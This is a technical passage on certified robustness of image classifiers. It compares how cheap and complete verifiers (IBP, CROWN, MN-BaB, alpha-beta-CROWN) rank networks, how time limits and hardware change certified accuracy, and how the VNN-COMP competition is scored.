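COLT is an older training method that combines a convex relaxation with adversarial search. Its developers had verified their networks by mixed-integer programming, so MN-BaB replaced one computationally intensive verifier with another and added at most about half a point. The IBP network's published score came from interval bounds. Branch and bound also added little to that score, because the network's adversarial accuracy, which is an upper limit on its certified accuracy, was only 0.46 points higher.

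The CROWN-IBP network's certified accuracy rose the most, from 54.0% to 58.2%. Its published score also came from interval bounds. But the rise may not be due to the verifier alone. Müller and colleagues tried two saved versions of the network, and neither matched the clean accuracy in the original paper. The better one reached 71.27% instead of 71.52%, so its weights probably differ from those used for the published score.

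After re-verification, SABR still led at 2/255, where its certified accuracy of 62.57% exceeded the CROWN-IBP network's adversarial accuracy. At 8/255, SABR led IBP by 35.13% to 34.97% in the published scores, but the IBP network reached 35.30% when verified with MN-BaB, slightly more than either of the two SABR networks in the paper. SABR's remaining advantage at that radius was its clean accuracy, which was about three points higher.

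### Six networks under three verifiers

An appendix to *CTBENCH* gives a larger comparison. It takes the six CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 whose MN-BaB scores appeared earlier and adds their scores under IBP and CROWN-IBP, two verifiers that need less computation. The MN-BaB scores come from a cascade of all three verifiers, so no network's MN-BaB score can be lower than its IBP or CROWN-IBP score.

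| Training method | IBP (%) | CROWN-IBP (%) | MN-BaB (%) | MN-BaB minus IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 1.77 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 7.19 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 33.05 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 51.49 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 | 63.49 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 63.79 |

The IBP scores fall from each row to the next while the MN-BaB scores rise, so the two verifiers rank the six networks in opposite orders. The gap is largest for the MTL-IBP network, where IBP certifies 62 of the 10,000 images and MN-BaB certifies 6,441. The table also makes the earlier four-point rise for CROWN-IBP more plausible, since switching from interval bounds to branch and bound can produce a rise well above that on a network of that type.

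Together, the adversarial accuracies and MN-BaB scores of these networks determine which network is more robust in 12 of the 15 pairs, all except those among SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP. The IBP scores put all 12 pairs in the wrong order. The CROWN-IBP scores correctly order only one of them, the pair made up of the IBP and CROWN-IBP networks.

Random variation in training cannot account for the gaps of 30 to 60 points between IBP and MN-BaB on the newer networks. Mao and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds, and the standard deviation of the certified accuracy was between 0.09 and 0.68 points. That is enough to change the order of SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP, whose averages were 63.62%, 63.96% and 64.00%.

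Each of the two older networks ranks first under the verifier whose bounds it was trained to improve. The IBP network leads by more than four points under IBP. The CROWN-IBP network leads by 0.29 points under CROWN-IBP, a margin too small to mean much. The certified accuracy from a verifier that needs little compute therefore partly reflects how closely the training loss resembled that verifier.

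Switching between two branch-and-bound verifiers has a much smaller effect. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL in another test on CIFAR-10. They disagreed on 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255, so the certified accuracies from the two tools could differ by at most 0.15 and 0.09 points. Mao and colleagues concluded that such verifiers had matured and were converging on similar results. The agreement is weaker evidence about the images that neither tool certified (3,549 at 2/255), because both tools rest on the same principles and may fail on the same robust images.

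### CROWN scores and the change of order

The *CTBENCH* comparison includes CROWN-IBP bounds but not full CROWN, which also uses linear bounds for the inner layers. Kaulen and colleagues used full CROWN to check that their software reproduced earlier results. They retrained CIFAR-10 networks with four methods, using the best hyperparameters reported in earlier papers, then measured certified accuracy with CROWN and adversarial accuracy with an attack.

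| Training method | CROWN, 2/255 (%) | Adversarial, 2/255 (%) | CROWN, 8/255 (%) | Adversarial, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97 | 57.82 | 33.13 | 35.68 |
| IBP | 53.21 | 57.50 | 33.63 | 36.93 |
| MTL-IBP | 50.09 | 68.76 | 32.33 | 38.06 |
| SABR | 46.29 | 64.06 | 34.47 | 38.77 |

For MTL-IBP, they also list the scores that De Palma and colleagues had published for incomplete verification. At 2/255 the score was 51.35%, compared with a published 63.24% using branch and bound. At 8/255 the two scores were 34.64% and 35.44%. At each radius, the clean accuracy is the same for both scores, which suggests that they describe the same network. Branch and bound therefore added 11.89 percentage points at 2/255 and 0.80 at 8/255.

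At 2/255, the retrained networks rank in the order CROWN-IBP, IBP, MTL-IBP, SABR under CROWN. Under MN-BaB, the *CTBENCH* networks from the same four methods rank in the order MTL-IBP, SABR, CROWN-IBP, IBP. The two older methods rank above the two newer ones under CROWN and below them under MN-BaB, but the order within each pair is the same.

These two rankings compare networks with different weights, trained using different software and hyperparameters, so the change of order could come from the training instead of the verifier. We can't tell which from the retrained networks' scores alone, because the true robust accuracy of the retrained MTL-IBP network lies between 50.09% and 68.76%, a range that contains the retrained IBP network's entire range of 53.21% to 57.50%.

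The *CTBENCH* table provides the missing test because it evaluates the same weights with different verifiers. With CROWN-IBP bounds, the networks trained with CROWN-IBP and IBP have certified accuracies of 54.86% and 54.57%, while those trained with the newer methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, have 44.79% and 23.31%. With MN-BaB, both newer networks score higher than both older ones. Changing only the verifier can therefore reverse the ranking of the two pairs, at least when the verifier that needs less compute is CROWN-IBP.

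The order of the two newer methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, reverses between the two sources. MTL-IBP is almost four points ahead of SABR in the CROWN scores from Kaulen and colleagues, but more than 21 points behind it in the CROWN-IBP scores from *CTBENCH*. Full CROWN may lose less certified accuracy than CROWN-IBP does on MTL-IBP networks, or the MTL-IBP networks in the two sources may differ. Distinguishing these explanations would require running full CROWN on the *CTBENCH* weights.

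The CROWN-IBP network's 53.97% in the retraining table also calls for caution. It matches the original CROWN-IBP network's published score to two decimal places, even though the networks have different architectures and clean accuracies (67.26% and 71.52%). The match could be a coincidence or a copying error. An error could change which of the two older methods ranks first under CROWN, but the IBP network's 53.21% would still be above both newer methods.

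### Unstable neurons

Loose bounds from two sources could explain why the newer networks lose so much certified accuracy under verifiers that use little compute. Relaxing unstable neurons one at a time loosens the bounds, and IBP loosens them further even when every ReLU is stable.

Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons in two ways for the same six networks. They first drew 50 random perturbations for each image and counted the neurons that were on for some and off for others. This gives a lower bound on the true share, since other perturbations might switch more neurons. They then counted the neurons whose IBP interval contains zero. This gives an upper bound, since a loose interval can contain zero even if the neuron never switches.

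| Training method | Lower bound (%) | Upper bound from IBP (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97 | 1.26 | 0.29 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16 | 1.69 | 0.53 |
| TAPS | 1.00 | 1.68 | 0.68 |
| SABR | 1.37 | 2.82 | 1.45 |
| STAPS | 1.32 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53 | 3.42 | 1.89 |

Both estimates are higher for MTL-IBP than for IBP, so a verifier has more ReLUs to relax or split. The difference between the estimates also matters, because CROWN-IBP takes its inner intervals from IBP and therefore relaxes every neuron that IBP marks as unstable. Up to 55% of those neurons may be stable in the MTL-IBP network, compared with at most 23% in the IBP network. A verifier with tighter inner intervals can treat the stable ones exactly.

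All six shares are small compared with that of an adversarially trained network. Müller and colleagues used interval bounds to count unstable ReLUs in their own CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. They found that 1.18% were unstable after IBP training, 3.67% after SABR training and 65.5% after training on PGD attacks. This helps explain why MN-BaB can certify most of the robust images for a SABR network but almost none for a PGD-trained one.

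The number of unstable neurons explains only part of the pattern, however. The CROWN-IBP and TAPS networks have almost the same upper bound, 1.69% and 1.68%, yet IBP certifies 49.92% of the images for the first and 28.22% for the second. The SABR network has more unstable neurons than the STAPS network on both estimates, but IBP certifies 12.12% of the images for SABR and 0.72% for STAPS. The error that IBP makes in stable parts of the network is a likely reason for both discrepancies.

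### Propagation tightness

Propagation tightness measures that second error. It is the half-width of the best possible output interval divided by the half-width of the interval from IBP, after replacing the network with a linear one that matches it near the image. To build the linear network, fix every ReLU in the state it has at the unperturbed image. Let $D^{(k)}$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each ReLU in layer $k$ that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The effect of the input on the output is then a single matrix,

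$$M=W^{(L)}D^{(L-1)}W^{(L-1)}\cdots D^{(1)}W^{(1)}$$

If every pixel can move by $\epsilon$, the exact half-width for output $i$ is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values in row $i$ of $M$. IBP takes absolute values in each layer before it multiplies, which gives a different matrix,

$$\overline M=|W^{(L)}|D^{(L-1)}|W^{(L-1)}|\cdots D^{(1)}|W^{(1)}|$$

The propagation tightness of output $i$ is therefore

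$$\tau_i=\frac{\sum_j |M_{ij}|}{\sum_j \overline M_{ij}}$$

It lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means IBP is almost exact for the linear network, and a value near 0 means IBP's interval is far too wide.

The margin $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+4)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)-0.5$ on $[-1,1]$, from the discussion of cascades, shows that tightness can fall even without unstable neurons. Both ReLUs are always on, so $M=2-1=1$. IBP adds the absolute values and gets $\overline M=2+1=3$. The tightness is 1/3, which explains why IBP could not certify this input. If the second ReLU were added instead of subtracted, $M$ and $\overline M$ would both be 3 and the tightness would be 1.

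A tightness of 1 thus requires that the paths from a pixel to an output do not cancel. Training that pushes the tightness towards 1 restricts the weights, which can lower accuracy. The error can also build up over many layers. Müller and colleagues found that most linear and convolutional layers in their networks widened the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100, and that the growth was exponential in depth unless training specifically targeted interval bounds.

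Mao and colleagues plotted the tightness of their networks' interval bounds against certified accuracy from MN-BaB. At the small radii, 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy always fell as tightness rose, and the networks with the highest certified accuracy had a tightness close to 0. This matches the reversal between the IBP and MN-BaB scores.

Low tightness leads to a low IBP score almost by definition, but its link to a high MN-BaB score is a correlation across a handful of training methods. PGD training restricts the weights even less, yet MN-BaB fails almost completely on the resulting networks. Loosening the restriction improves the MN-BaB score only as long as branch and bound can make up for the looser bounds.

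At the larger radii, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the tightness was much higher and its relation to certified accuracy was less clear. The training settings suggest that this is because the newer methods train much more like IBP at the larger radius, which leaves less certified accuracy for a better verifier to recover. At 2/255, the best SABR setting in *CTBENCH* propagated boxes with a radius of only 0.3/255, whereas at 8/255 the boxes had 70% of the full radius. The best weight for MTL-IBP's interval loss is also much larger at 8/255.

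Verifiers can disagree even at a large radius. At 8/255, the network trained with COLT, which does not use interval bounds, had a gap of 4.21 points between the accuracy MN-BaB certified and its adversarial accuracy. The gap for the IBP network was 0.13 points.

### Tuning with a cheap verifier

Certified training has many hyperparameters, and checking every candidate network by branch and bound takes too long. Certifying the MTL-IBP network at 2/255 took Mao and colleagues about 75 hours on one GPU. Researchers who tune a method therefore want a fast verifier to pick the promising candidates, which works only if the verifier ranks the networks in roughly the right order.

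Müller and colleagues trained a series of SABR networks with box radii ranging from the full perturbation radius down to 1.25% of it. They evaluated each network on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with IBP, MN-BaB and DeepPoly, a linear-bound verifier that uses the same type of relaxation as CROWN. With full-size boxes, which amount to IBP training, the three certified accuracies were almost equal. As the boxes shrank, clean and adversarial accuracy rose, but the IBP score fell quickly and the DeepPoly score fell more slowly. The MN-BaB score rose at first and fell only once the boxes became too small for certification.

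A researcher who chose the box size by IBP score would therefore settle on plain IBP training, or something close to it, and miss the improvement. De Palma and colleagues similarly observed that the best MTL-IBP weight depends on the verifier.

Kaulen and colleagues tested how well tuning works with a better verifier that still takes little compute. For each training method they ran three automated searches of 100 trials each. The searches scored each network by its clean accuracy and by its certified accuracy under a cascade of IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. The result was a Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on one measure without losing on the other. They then thinned out near-duplicates from this front and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on the remaining networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

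To compare the cheap and complete scores, they used Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ networks without ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{k=1}^{n} d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of network $k$. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. Here are the correlations, with the number of networks in brackets:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
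|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.74 (11) | 1.00 (13) | 0.62 (9) |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.85 (10) | 1.00 (8) | 0.70 (5) |
| SABR | 0.67 (11) | 0.84 (12) | 0.39 (7) |
| MTL-IBP | 0.33 (10) | 0.98 (12) | 1.00 (2) |

The 12 correlations average 0.76 but vary widely. At 8/255, the scores that take little compute predict the order of the networks well for all four methods. At 2/255, the correlation for MTL-IBP is only 0.33. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of ten networks has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{9}$, also 0.33, so this result is compatible with these scores carrying no information about the order. The perfect correlation for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet is weak evidence because it comes from two networks, for which the only possible values are 1 and −1.

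An average of 0.76 is compatible with the exact reversal in *CTBENCH* (a correlation of −1) because the comparisons differ. Kaulen and colleagues ranked networks that all came from the same training method, while the *CTBENCH* table ranks one network from each of six methods. The table also uses IBP as the fast verifier, although CROWN-IBP bounds still have a correlation of −0.94 with MN-BaB. CROWN can therefore be useful for choosing among IBP-trained networks and still be misleading about whether MTL-IBP is better than IBP.

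On a Pareto front built from CROWN scores, a network with a higher CROWN score always has lower clean accuracy. If the complete verifier reverses the order of two such networks, the one with the lower CROWN score has both higher clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy, so the front shows a trade-off that does not exist. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, this makes it risky to run the complete verifier only on the network with the best CROWN score. Running it on several candidates from the front, as Kaulen and colleagues did, reduces the risk.

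The correlations cover only networks that had already reached the front. A network that scored poorly with CROWN but very well with branch and bound would have dropped out earlier, so it would not appear in the table. The searches at 2/255 also required a certified accuracy of at least 40%. The MTL-IBP network from *CTBENCH* scores 23.31% with CROWN-IBP bounds, so it might have failed this requirement unless full CROWN does much better on it. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations give an incomplete picture and say that a proper analysis would need too much computation.

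They justify tuning with CROWN, which takes less computation than branch and bound, by its results. At 2/255, their search found an MTL-IBP network with 79.87% clean and 64.54% certified accuracy, against 78.82% and 64.41% in *CTBENCH*. For SABR, it found 80.15% and 64.44%, against 77.86% and 63.61%. The two sets of certified accuracies come from different complete verifiers, and MTL-IBP's gain in certified accuracy is smaller than its variation between seeds, but the clean accuracies are higher by one to two points. Tuning with CROWN was therefore good enough to match or improve on the earlier networks, though it is unknown how much better a search guided by branch and bound would have done.

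## What happens when the timeout, hardware or settings change

Researchers usually stop a branch-and-bound verifier after 300 to 1,000 seconds per image. The certified accuracy of a fixed network therefore depends on how much work the verifier can do in that time.

### Why a complete verifier becomes incomplete

A time limit can stop branch and bound before it has resolved every case. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that modern verifiers routinely use such limits and so give up completeness in practice. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) treats alpha-beta-CROWN as a function that takes four inputs, including the maximum computing time, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown".

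Certified accuracy counts "false" and "unknown" in the same way, although only "false" shows that the network is not robust at that image. Let $t_i$ be the time the verifier needs to prove image $i$ robust, with $t_i=\infty$ if no proof exists. For a test set of $N$ images and a limit of $T$ seconds,

$$C(T)=\frac{\#\{i:\ t_i\le T\}}{N}$$

As the timeout $T$ grows, the certified accuracy $C(T)$ rises towards the true robust accuracy. The curves for two networks can cross, so the network that scores higher at 100 seconds may score lower at 1,000. The formula assumes that the verifier works the same way at every timeout. This was not quite true of the 2021 version of alpha-beta-CROWN, because the time it spent on mixed-integer programming depended on the timeout.

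The curve usually flattens because each further level of splitting can double the number of cases. If the verifier has to split every case at every level, ten times as much time allows only $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ more levels, and an image that needs ten more levels would take about a thousand times as long.

### From seconds to cases

A timeout limits the number of cases the verifier can bound. If the verifier bounds $B$ cases at once and each batch takes $\tau$ seconds, it can bound at most about $BT/\tau$ cases in $T$ seconds. The batch size $B$ depends mainly on GPU memory and network size, and $\tau$ depends on the GPU's speed, the software and the bounding method. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a GPU can process tens of thousands of cases at once.

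For example, suppose a proof needs a full search tree with 14 levels of splits, and each batch takes half a second whatever its size. With a batch size of 1,024, the verifier needs 41 batches, or about 20 seconds. With a batch size of 16, it needs 2,051 batches, or about 1,026 seconds, which exceeds a 1,000-second limit. In practice, a smaller batch takes less time, so the gap would be narrower. Batch size matters little for easy images, because a search with only a few open cases cannot fill a large batch.

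Kaulen and colleagues ran alpha-beta-CROWN on Nvidia H100 GPUs with the largest batch size that fitted in memory. The batch size was 1,024 for the standard CNN7 on CIFAR-10, 512 for a wider version of the network, and only 16 for CNN7 on TinyImageNet, where the images have four times as many pixels and there are 200 classes. The time limit for CNN7 was 1,000 seconds on both datasets, but the verifier probably got through far fewer branch-and-bound cases in that time on TinyImageNet.

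Hardware varies even more between research groups. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) allows 600 seconds per image and lists six GPU models, from the GTX 1080 Ti, a 2017 consumer card, to the A100. If one GPU runs the whole search $s$ times as fast as another, a limit of $T$ seconds on the faster GPU equals a limit of $sT$ on the slower one. The group with the faster GPU then gets a certified accuracy of $C(sT)$ and the other group gets $C(T)$, although both would report the same limit.

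Changing the software version has a similar effect. Between *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of alpha-beta-CROWN added cutting planes and a branching method for general nonlinear functions. In 2025 they also reported that a new framework could cut total running time by more than half when verifying Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a control system is stable. If image classifiers gained as much, a 1,000-second limit in the new version would allow as much work as a limit of more than 2,000 seconds in the old one.

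The branching rule determines how many cases a proof needs. Suppose we add ten terms $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1),\dots,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_{10})$ to the three-ReLU margin from the section on verifiers, with $c=0.25$, where each $w_j$ is a separate input between −1 and 1. The added terms are never negative and can all be zero, so the true minimum is still 0.25. Alpha-CROWN's bound is also still −0.25, because it can bound each added term below by zero.

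A rule that first splits the neuron with input $x$ needs three bound computations, one for the whole problem and one for each half. Splitting the ten added neurons first doesn't improve the bound and leaves 1,024 open cases. The verifier must still split each of them on $x$, which brings the total to 4,095 computations. Practical rules, such as the fast one from De Palma and colleagues, try to avoid this waste by estimating how much each split would help.

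Two studies with the same time limit may therefore use very different amounts of computation. At 2/255, with the same architecture and 1,000-second limit, verification took an average of about 131 hours per MTL-IBP network in the study by Kaulen and colleagues, compared with 75 hours for the *CTBENCH* network. At 8/255, De Palma reports verification runs of under eight hours, while Kaulen and colleagues report averages of 25 to 43 hours per network, depending on the training method. The networks and verifiers also differed, as did the time limits at 8/255, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the hardware.

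### Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds

Changing only the time limit gives a cleaner test. Kaulen and colleagues did this for the networks on their Pareto fronts, which their search had selected for good combinations of clean and certified accuracy. The fronts at 2/255 contained ten MTL-IBP networks and eleven SABR networks. The table gives the total verification time for each method's networks.

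| Dataset and method | Limits compared (s) | Hours at 1,000 s | Hours at shorter limit | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 2/255, MTL-IBP | 1,000 and 100 | 1,311 | 208 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255, SABR | 1,000 and 100 | 1,585 | 227 | 7.0 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255, MTL-IBP | 1,000 and 250 | 208 | 119 | 1.7 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255, SABR | 1,000 and 250 | 888 | 445 | 2.0 |

Kaulen and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 time saving as more than tenfold, but their figures give factors of 6.3 and 7.0. Cutting the time limit to a tenth cannot reduce running time by more than a factor of ten, because no image's running time falls by more than that, and the time for images that finish within 100 seconds does not change.

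Most of the networks on the CIFAR-10 fronts stayed on them with the 100-second limit. TinyImageNet needed about 250 seconds for a similarly accurate front. Longer limits still raised certified accuracy but usually changed the networks' relative positions little. A short limit can therefore be enough to select networks, even though it understates their certified accuracy.

The running times also limit how many images the extra time can have affected. Assume that the shorter runs match the first 100 seconds of the longer ones, and let $p$ be the average share of images still running at 100 seconds. For the MTL-IBP networks, the totals work out at 47.2 seconds per image under the long limit and 7.5 under the short one. Each image still running at 100 seconds contributes 100 seconds to the short total, so $100p\le 7.5$. The longer limit adds at most 900 seconds for each such image, so $900p\ge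 47.2-7.5=39.7$. Hence

$$4.4\%\le p\le 7.5\%$$

The same calculation for SABR gives 4.9% to 7.4%. So, on average, the last 900 seconds added at most about 7.5 points to certified accuracy. The gain was smaller if the verifier refuted some of these images or left them undecided.

This is too little to reverse the largest differences between methods. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy was 64.61%, 8.62 points above IBP's 55.99%. But SABR's best was 64.49%, only 12 images out of 10,000 behind MTL-IBP, and the verifier was still working on hundreds of images per network at 100 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that much shorter limits are enough to distinguish performance differences between methods, but their results do not establish this for leads as small as MTL-IBP's over SABR, because a few images finishing late could reverse the order.

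A short time limit can also favour particular architectures. Kaulen and colleagues compared CNN7 with narrower, wider, shallower and deeper networks in a preliminary experiment with a 300-second limit. The wide CNN7 did very well, but they caution that the short limit may have favoured smaller models and that the wide network's advantage might grow with more time. The wide network also had half the batch size of the standard one.

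### The cost of a verified image

The average running times differ greatly between training methods. Kaulen and colleagues report these averages over the full test sets, in seconds per image, for CNN7 with a 1,000-second limit:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 7.4 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| CROWN-IBP | 27.1 | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| SABR | 52.0 | 15.5 | 45.7 |
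| MTL-IBP | 47.4 | 11.7 | 37.4 |

At 2/255, verifying an average SABR network takes seven times as much GPU time as verifying an average IBP network, or about 145 GPU-hours compared with 21 for a test set of 10,000 images. CIFAR-10 at 2/255 takes longer than TinyImageNet for three of the four methods, even though its images are smaller. Kaulen and colleagues attribute this to the larger gains from complete verification on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On the other benchmarks, incomplete verifiers can certify most of the images that are provably robust.

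Most images finish quickly, and a small share takes up most of the time. Verification averages 7.4 seconds per image for the IBP networks, so at most 0.7% of their images can reach the 1,000-second limit. The maximum is 5.2% for SABR and 4.7% for MTL-IBP, so raising the limit could improve their scores much more than those of the IBP networks.

The order of the methods changes at 8/255, where IBP networks take longer to verify than MTL-IBP networks. This may be partly due to which networks ended up on the fronts. Kaulen and colleagues let the search mix clean loss into IBP training, and the resulting front ranged from a network with 62.20% clean and 28.33% certified accuracy to networks trained much more strongly for certification. The "IBP" figures in this table are averages over such networks and may not hold for standard IBP training.

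Running time is also a poor predictor of certified accuracy. On MNIST at radius 0.3, with a 300-second limit, verification took an average of 55.0 seconds per image for MTL-IBP networks and 4.8 seconds for SABR networks. Yet representative networks from the two methods' fronts had similar certified accuracies, 93.73% for MTL-IBP and 93.55% for SABR.

Verification can take more computation than the hyperparameter search that produced the networks. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues list 237 hours for the search and 1,315 hours for the complete verification of ten networks. On TinyImageNet, where training is slower and only two MTL-IBP networks needed complete verification, the search took 1,577 hours and the verification took 208.

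### What remains open after 1,000 seconds

The *CTBENCH* results at 2/255 do not establish how three networks rank by true robust accuracy, because their ranges between certified and adversarial accuracy overlap: 64.41% to 67.69% for MTL-IBP, 64.21% to 66.09% for STAPS and 63.61% to 65.56% for SABR.

More computation can narrow such a range from both ends. Mao and colleagues measured the adversarial accuracy of these networks with a PGD attack combined with the branch-and-bound attack in MN-BaB. A longer search may prove more images robust, which raises the lower end, or find more misclassified points, which lowers the upper end.

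The MTL-IBP network has 328 open images and the STAPS network has 188. To show that MTL-IBP is the more robust of the two, a verifier would have to close the 1.68-point gap between MTL-IBP's certified accuracy and STAPS's adversarial accuracy. That would take 169 new results, in any mix of proofs for the MTL-IBP network and successful attacks on the STAPS network.

The same comparison for all five *CTBENCH* settings shows how often the reported accuracies determine the true order. Each setting has six certified training methods, so there are 15 pairs of networks. A pair counts as ordered if one range lies entirely above the other or if the two ranges touch at a single value, which happens twice.

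| Setting | Smallest range (points) | Largest range (points) | Ordered pairs out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 14 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.11 | 3.28 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 15 |

The ranges are widest for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but the results still determine the order of most pairs there because the methods differ by several points. On MNIST at radius 0.3, all six certified accuracies lie within 0.31 points, which is less than the width of the smallest range, so the results do not determine the order of any pair, even though the table of scores ranks all six. At 8/255, the five pairs whose order is determined all include the CROWN-IBP network, which is clearly below the rest. These counts describe individual networks, and retraining with another random seed could change them.

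Newer training methods can widen the ranges. De Palma trains certified networks to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained "teacher" network, a technique called distillation. The next table compares four methods with and without distillation on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. CC-IBP resembles MTL-IBP but mixes margins instead of losses, and IBP-R adds an interval-based penalty to adversarial training. Each cell gives mean certified accuracy, then mean accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

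| Base method | Without distillation (%) | With distillation (%) | Change in the range's width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 63.51 to 69.03 | 64.43 to 70.62 | +0.67 |
| MTL-IBP | 63.21 to 68.71 | 64.09 to 70.51 | +0.92 |
| SABR | 63.54 to 68.25 | 64.33 to 70.09 | +1.05 |
| IBP-R | 60.84 to 67.53 | 61.74 to 68.98 | +0.55 |

Distillation raised average certified accuracy and average accuracy under attack for every method, but it raised accuracy under attack by more, which widened the gap between them. The additional images in the gap may be robust ones that the verifier could not prove robust within 600 seconds, or non-robust ones that AutoAttack failed to break. In the first case, certified accuracy understates the benefit of distillation. Accuracy under attack is probably also a looser upper bound on robust accuracy here than in *CTBENCH*, since Mao and colleagues found their branch-and-bound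 attack slightly stronger than AutoAttack on certifiably trained networks.

### Networks from adversarial training

Time limits matter most for networks trained only against attacks. In all five settings, including CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues failed to certify any of ten images for networks trained with PGD or with EDAC, a newer form of adversarial training. They put the certified accuracy of all these networks at about zero.

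If a verifier could certify 26% of a network's images within the time limit, a random sample of ten would still contain no certifiable image about 5% of the time. De Palma tested the teacher networks on 500 images each, using OVAL with a 600-second limit. The results differ considerably between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Teacher certified (%) | Distilled network certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1.2 | 64.4 |
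| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.4 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.0 | 5.6 |

ImageNet64 is the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The larger samples support the estimate of roughly zero on CIFAR-10, but on TinyImageNet the verifier certified 87 of 500 images for the adversarially trained teacher. If Mao and colleagues' network had the same rate, they would have had about a 15% chance of certifying none of ten random images. Their network may also have been harder to verify, because the two studies differ in training as well as in verifier and time limit.

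Verification time also affects how many test images are used and which ones. De Palma used the first 500 because branch and bound takes so long on the teachers. The distilled TinyImageNet network has a certified accuracy of 32.6% on those images, while such networks average 27.61% on the full test set. For ImageNet64, the figures are 5.6% and 14.12%. A random sample of 500 ImageNet64 images would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the 8.5-point difference. The first 500 images are probably not representative of the rest. The comparison between teacher and distilled network is still fair because both were tested on the same images, but neither score is a good estimate for the full test set.

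### Default and tuned configurations

Besides its time limit and batch size, a branch-and-bound verifier has many settings, such as the number of steps for optimising slopes and the rule for choosing splits. Kaulen and colleagues state that careful tuning is crucial for getting strong results from alpha-beta-CROWN, but they used its standard configuration because tuned settings might have helped one training method or architecture more than another.

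Using default settings avoids deliberately favouring one network, but the defaults may still suit some networks better than others, because the best settings may depend on how many unstable neurons a network has. For example, a long optimisation of the initial bounds might verify many images without any splits on one network but only take time away from the search on another. Tuning the verifier for each network would bring each score closer to the true robust accuracy, but the scores would then also depend on how much tuning each network received.

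Researchers have begun to automate the tuning of verifier settings. According to Kaulen and colleagues, König and colleagues used automated configuration in 2022 to build sets of complementary mixed-integer programming solvers that speed up verification. In *Automated Algorithm Configuration of α,β-CROWN* (2026), Kaulen and Hoos applied automated configuration to the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN. A configuration found this way can change a network's certified accuracy even when the time limit, GPU and software version stay the same.

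## What verifier competitions show about solving power and wrong answers

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, runs many verifiers on the same networks and inputs under the same time limits. It also penalises wrong answers, whereas a false proof raises certified accuracy by as much as a true one.

### Rules and scoring

Ladner and colleagues report that the main track of the 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. An instance consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. The organisers ran every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Each team chose from three options, two with a GPU and one with 64 virtual processors but no GPU. Equal cost prevented teams from winning by using more expensive hardware, though the machines could still differ in speed.

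The developers chose the settings of their own tools. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, state that participants had to do this before the final test sets became public, so they could tune for a type of network but not for particular images. In 2026 the developers of NNV adapted their method to each benchmark, whereas the developers of NeuralSAT say that their tool needs no tuning. The results therefore reflect both the tools and how they were tuned.

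A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer costs 150, and an undecided instance earns nothing. If a tool's answer is right with probability $p$, giving it pays on average only when

$$10p-150(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when } p>93.75\%$$

On each benchmark, the best tool scores 100 and the others receive a proportional share. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400, followed by Vibecheck with 2,278.6, PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. Vibecheck was new, and its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Without penalties for wrong answers, NeuralSAT would have finished ahead of PyRAT.

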